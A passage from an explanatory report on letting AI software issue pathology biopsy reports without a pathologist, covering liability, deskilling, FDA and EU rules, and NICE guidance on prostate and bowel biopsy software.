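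Digital slides offer a partial remedy, because a laboratory can keep the cleared images and give trainees a random selection to read. Training would have to change first. NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and tests to fund, notes in the scope for its appraisal of prostate software, *Artificial Intelligence technologies to assist histopathology for prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026), that existing histopathology training uses glass slides and does not cover reading whole-slide images. The extra reading would use some of the time saved, but the random selection could also serve as an audit if an experienced pathologist checked the trainees' answers.

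No study appears to have measured what happens to pathologists' skills after years of AI-only reporting. Jia and colleagues want researchers to track clinicians' learning without using the results to criticize individuals. A laboratory could start by testing its pathologists on the same mixed set of slides before it introduces the software and each year afterwards.

### Who answers for an unread slide?

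If no pathologist sees a slide, it would be hard to blame one for missing the disease on it. Jia and colleagues consider this an advantage of the AI-only route. But they expect the manufacturer to employ clinicians to audit the AI-only reports, and warn that these clinicians could become liability sinks themselves.

How fair that would be depends on the audit. An auditor who reads a slide and overlooks a cancer has made an ordinary diagnostic error, but one who checks one slide in ten cannot know about a cancer in the other nine. If the company or the hospital chose the sampling rate, it should answer for cancers on the slides that the auditor did not check.

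The gastroenterologist could also face legal liability. A doctor who receives a normal biopsy report decides whether to stop investigating, and if the symptoms continued, a court might ask why the doctor relied on the report. To decide properly, the doctor would need to know that no person had read the slide. Laboratories would therefore have to mark AI-only reports clearly, which could lead some doctors to request a human reading and so reduce the saving.

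The shared route leaves much of the liability problem unsolved. A pathologist could still overrule COBIx's confident abnormal predictions, but if the software was right, the record would show that the pathologist had seen its warning. Jia and colleagues believe better explanations would make this fairer, but accept that health systems still need to work out how to divide liability.

### Opinions on AI working alone

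In the CONFIDENT-B lymph node trial, van Dooijeweert and colleagues are more cautious, describing algorithms that work without a pathologist as "not preferred and perhaps even undesirable in cancer diagnostics". One reason they give is the ethical and legal trouble that would follow a wrong diagnosis. They also argue that people and software have complementary strengths and do better together than either alone.

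Jia and colleagues partly agree, since their rules would send every biopsy that software labels cancerous to a pathologist, but they disagree about normal results. Reporting a biopsy as normal also rules out cancer, and a mistake there can delay treatment as much as a mistake in naming the tumour. When a lymph node from a woman with breast cancer is tested, the sole purpose is to exclude cancer. The case for a human reader is weaker for a biopsy from a normal-looking bowel, where cancer is unlikely and the main question is often inflammation.

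The available surveys are mostly about software that assists pathologists. In CONFIDENT-B, all four pathologists who used AI completed a survey. They gave the software an average of 4.75 out of 5 for ease of use and 4.5 for saving time, and most wanted to keep using it. Three agreed that they trusted its output, and the fourth was neutral. They could fall back on a stain whenever they found nothing, so we can't tell from their answers how they would feel about sending out a negative result that no pathologist had checked. Four people from one hospital are also too few to represent the profession.

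According to NICE, work by the Academy of Medical Sciences suggests that patients strongly support AI in healthcare if it improves quality and frees up time. The Royal College of Pathologists wants more discussion with patients to maintain public support. Neither source shows whether patients would accept an AI-only report on their own biopsy. Patients facing a month's wait for a pathologist might judge the risk differently from those facing a three-day wait.

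### What the FDA has authorised

In the United States, manufacturers may sell slide-reading software for diagnosis only for uses the FDA has authorised. In *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026), the regulatory consultancy Innolitics counted 51 AI devices that the FDA had authorised in pathology-related fields by April 2026. Only seven analysed whole-slide images, and most of the others were blood analysers, molecular tests and systems for examining loose cells.

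The FDA authorised Paige Prostate in September 2021 through the De Novo pathway, which is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. This set the pattern for software that helps pathologists diagnose disease from tissue slides. The FDA acknowledged that the software could produce false negatives and false positives, but considered these risks reduced because the software only assists a qualified pathologist, who weighs the patient's history and can order more tests. An AI-only report would remove the pathologist's review.

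The FDA later wrote the same condition into the rules for all similar products. It placed them in class II, the middle of three risk classes, which makes clearance less burdensome but adds special requirements, according to *FDA Down Classifies AI Software Algorithm Devices*, a notice from the College of American Pathologists. Under the rule itself, eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, the label must limit the software to use as an aid, alongside a complete standard evaluation of the slide image. Manufacturers must also test how the intended users perform with and without the software, and describe when it may fail.

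A product designed for AI-only reports could not meet the labelling rule. Its manufacturer would need a different classification. It would also need different evidence, because comparing pathologists with and without AI gives little information about how the AI performs on slides that no pathologist will open.

The FDA (2025) cleared Ibex's Galen Second Read for prostate biopsies in January 2025. It analyses only cases that a pathologist has already diagnosed as benign, and flags slides that may contain cancer. The pathologist can then change the diagnosis, reject the flag or order more tests. The clearance explicitly excludes using the output to rule out cancer, to avoid the normal examination of the slide, or as the only basis for diagnosis. Under AI-only reporting, software would issue the benign diagnoses itself instead of checking a pathologist's.

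Galen Second Read also measures how much tissue the image contains and how much of it is blurred, and gives a cancer score only if both are within set limits. This resembles the first step of the COBIx design, and shows that software can check image quality automatically even when it is strictly barred from ruling out disease. The FDA cleared the software only for images from one scanner model, so a laboratory with another model could not assume that the clearance applied.

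The table compares some FDA decisions on software for tissue and cervical slides. The date for Genius comes from Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab*.

| Product and year | What the software does | What people still examine |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPap, 1998 | Files up to 25% of cervical smears as negative | The other smears |
| Paige Prostate, 2021 | Marks the most suspicious spot after the pathologist's first review | Every slide |
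| Genius, 2024 | Selects images of cervical cells | A gallery of cells from every case |
| Galen Second Read, 2025 | Flags suspicious slides in cases called benign | Every slide |
| ArteraAI Breast, 2026 | Estimates the outlook for patients already diagnosed with breast cancer | Every slide, in the usual way |

The FDA cleared ArteraAI Breast on 4 May 2026. It helps doctors estimate a patient's prognosis, and the FDA requires them to use it alongside a complete standard evaluation. The clearance includes a predetermined change control plan, which lets the manufacturer make agreed changes without a new application for each one. Jia and colleagues hope such plans could give hospitals and companies room to adjust the routing rules. A plan might cover a new confidence threshold, but a change from assisting pathologists to replacing them would alter the product's intended use and almost certainly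 need a new review.

Laboratories can obtain some products that are not authorised for diagnosis. In March 2026, PathAI (2026) announced that its skin software, PathAssist Derm, had received the FDA's breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed up development and review. The company still labels it for research use only. pharmaceuticalmanufacturer.media's *Leica Biosystems brings Tempus pathology products to Aperio AI Store* describes an online store that offers Paige PanCancer Detect, which looks for more than 40 types of cancer, also for research only. The Paige Prostate suite in the same store is restricted to research too, even though the FDA authorised Paige Prostate for assisting diagnosis. A laboratory therefore has to check a product's version and intended use as well as its name.

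### Has no device been approved to work alone?

Jia and colleagues state that no AI medical device has been approved for autonomous use, but in 1998 the FDA allowed AutoPap to file cervical smears without human review. AutoPap predates deep learning, so it arguably falls outside what they meant by AI. However, it classified images and issued negative results that nobody checked, which is the arrangement they present as new.

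Other specialties have more recent examples. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. A primary care clinic can act on its result without an eye specialist reading the photographs. In Europe, Oxipit's ChestLink received a CE mark in 2022 for AI-only reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence. The statement was therefore already wrong when Jia and colleagues published it in 2025.

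As of December 2026, the FDA still appears not to have authorized any AI to report tissue biopsies without a pathologist. Its decisions on Paige Prostate and Galen Second Read keep a pathologist responsible for every slide, and newer clearances such as ArteraAI Breast have not changed this. Genius also requires a screener to look through its gallery for every case.

The exceptions show that regulators will consider AI-only results for a narrow task. IDx-DR screens for one disease, and a positive result leads to an examination by a specialist. ChestLink leaves every abnormal X-ray to a radiologist. COBIx would also leave abnormal cases to a person, but reporting a colon biopsy as normal requires excluding many diseases, and a normal result often ends the investigation.

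### European law

In the European Union, software that helps diagnose disease from tissue falls under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR). Software for diagnosing cancer is in class C, the second-highest of four risk classes, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The IVDR does not forbid AI-only reports. The manufacturer must state the product's intended use and provide evidence for it, and the CE mark covers only that use. A company with a CE mark for software that assists pathologists therefore cannot market it for reporting biopsies without a pathologist under the same mark.

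The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk AI, which includes any AI medical device that needs independent assessment, such as class C cancer software. Under Article 14, manufacturers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

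The Act does not require a person to confirm each result before anyone acts on it. It requires this only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, where two people must verify a match. For other systems, the amount of oversight should suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system works. A laboratory could argue that random audits, alarms for unusual case mixes and the power to suspend the software provide enough oversight for normal bowel biopsies.

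A regulator could reply that nobody can reverse a false normal result on a slide that nobody has opened. An audit might find the error only weeks after the patient received the report. The laboratory could then correct the report, and the audit would protect later patients, but neither would have stopped the false result from reaching this patient.

The duty in Article 14 does not yet bind makers of diagnostic devices, so it is still uncertain how strictly authorities will apply it. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave these makers until August 2027, and in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date. The choice of overseer also affects liability. If a hospital appointed one pathologist to oversee thousands of AI-only reports, it could create the kind of liability sink that Jia and colleagues want to avoid.

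### Guidance in Britain

NICE is appraising AI for prostate biopsies and expects to publish its guidance on 21 April 2027, after a committee meeting scheduled for 18 November 2026. For now, its April 2026 scope is the best indication of its approach.

NICE's scope covers software used for triage or as a first or second reader. NICE specifies that nobody should use the software in any of these roles to make final decisions without a pathologist's oversight. It also plans to issue guidance only for the uses covered by each product's CE mark.

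The NICE scope covers eight products. Those from Aiforia, Ibex and Paige have CE marks under the current IVDR. Three others have CE marks under the older European rules, one is still going through the regulatory process, and one had no CE or UK mark when NICE published the scope. A product's inclusion in the appraisal therefore does not mean that a hospital may already use it.

NICE will compare pathologists who use AI with pathologists who don't. Its planned measures include missed cancers, overtreatment, extra stains, and the proportion of slides unsuitable for the software. These results would help a hospital decide whether to buy an assistive tool, but they would not show what happens when no pathologist reads the slides unless the studies also report the software's accuracy alone and follow the patients it would have cleared.

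A favourable decision would carry unusual weight because it could bring national funding. According to NICE's *Faster, fairer access to HealthTech under new national programme*, a small number of technologies will now receive funding across the NHS, much as recommended medicines do. AI for prostate and breast biopsies is one of the first two topics, along with the sponge test for Barrett's oesophagus. NICE describes the AI as supporting pathologists by reducing routine work and speeding up high-risk cases. National funding could spread concurrent reading and prioritisation to many hospitals while AI-only reports remained outside the guidance.

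Wales has been more cautious, even about AI that only assists pathologists. In August 2024, Health Technology Wales found too little evidence to support routine use of AI on prostate biopsies and asked for more research into its costs and its effects in ordinary practice (*Guidance published on AI assisted tools for prostate cancer diagnosis*). Browning and colleagues had not yet published the results of Articulate Pro.

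In 2026, NICE backed five AI tools that read MRI scans for prostate cancer. The backing is temporary while researchers collect more evidence, according to pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use*, and it does not apply to biopsy slides.

The Royal College of Pathologists supports AI that assists its members. According to NICE, the college's position statement recognises that AI could free pathologists from routine and repetitive work and make diagnoses more accurate or consistent. The college also wants laboratories to audit the quality of AI-assisted reports, and its workforce strategy for 2025 to 2028 includes plans for recommendations on automation and AI. Normal biopsies are an obvious example of routine work, but letting software sign the reports is a bigger step than using it to help pathologists read the biopsies.
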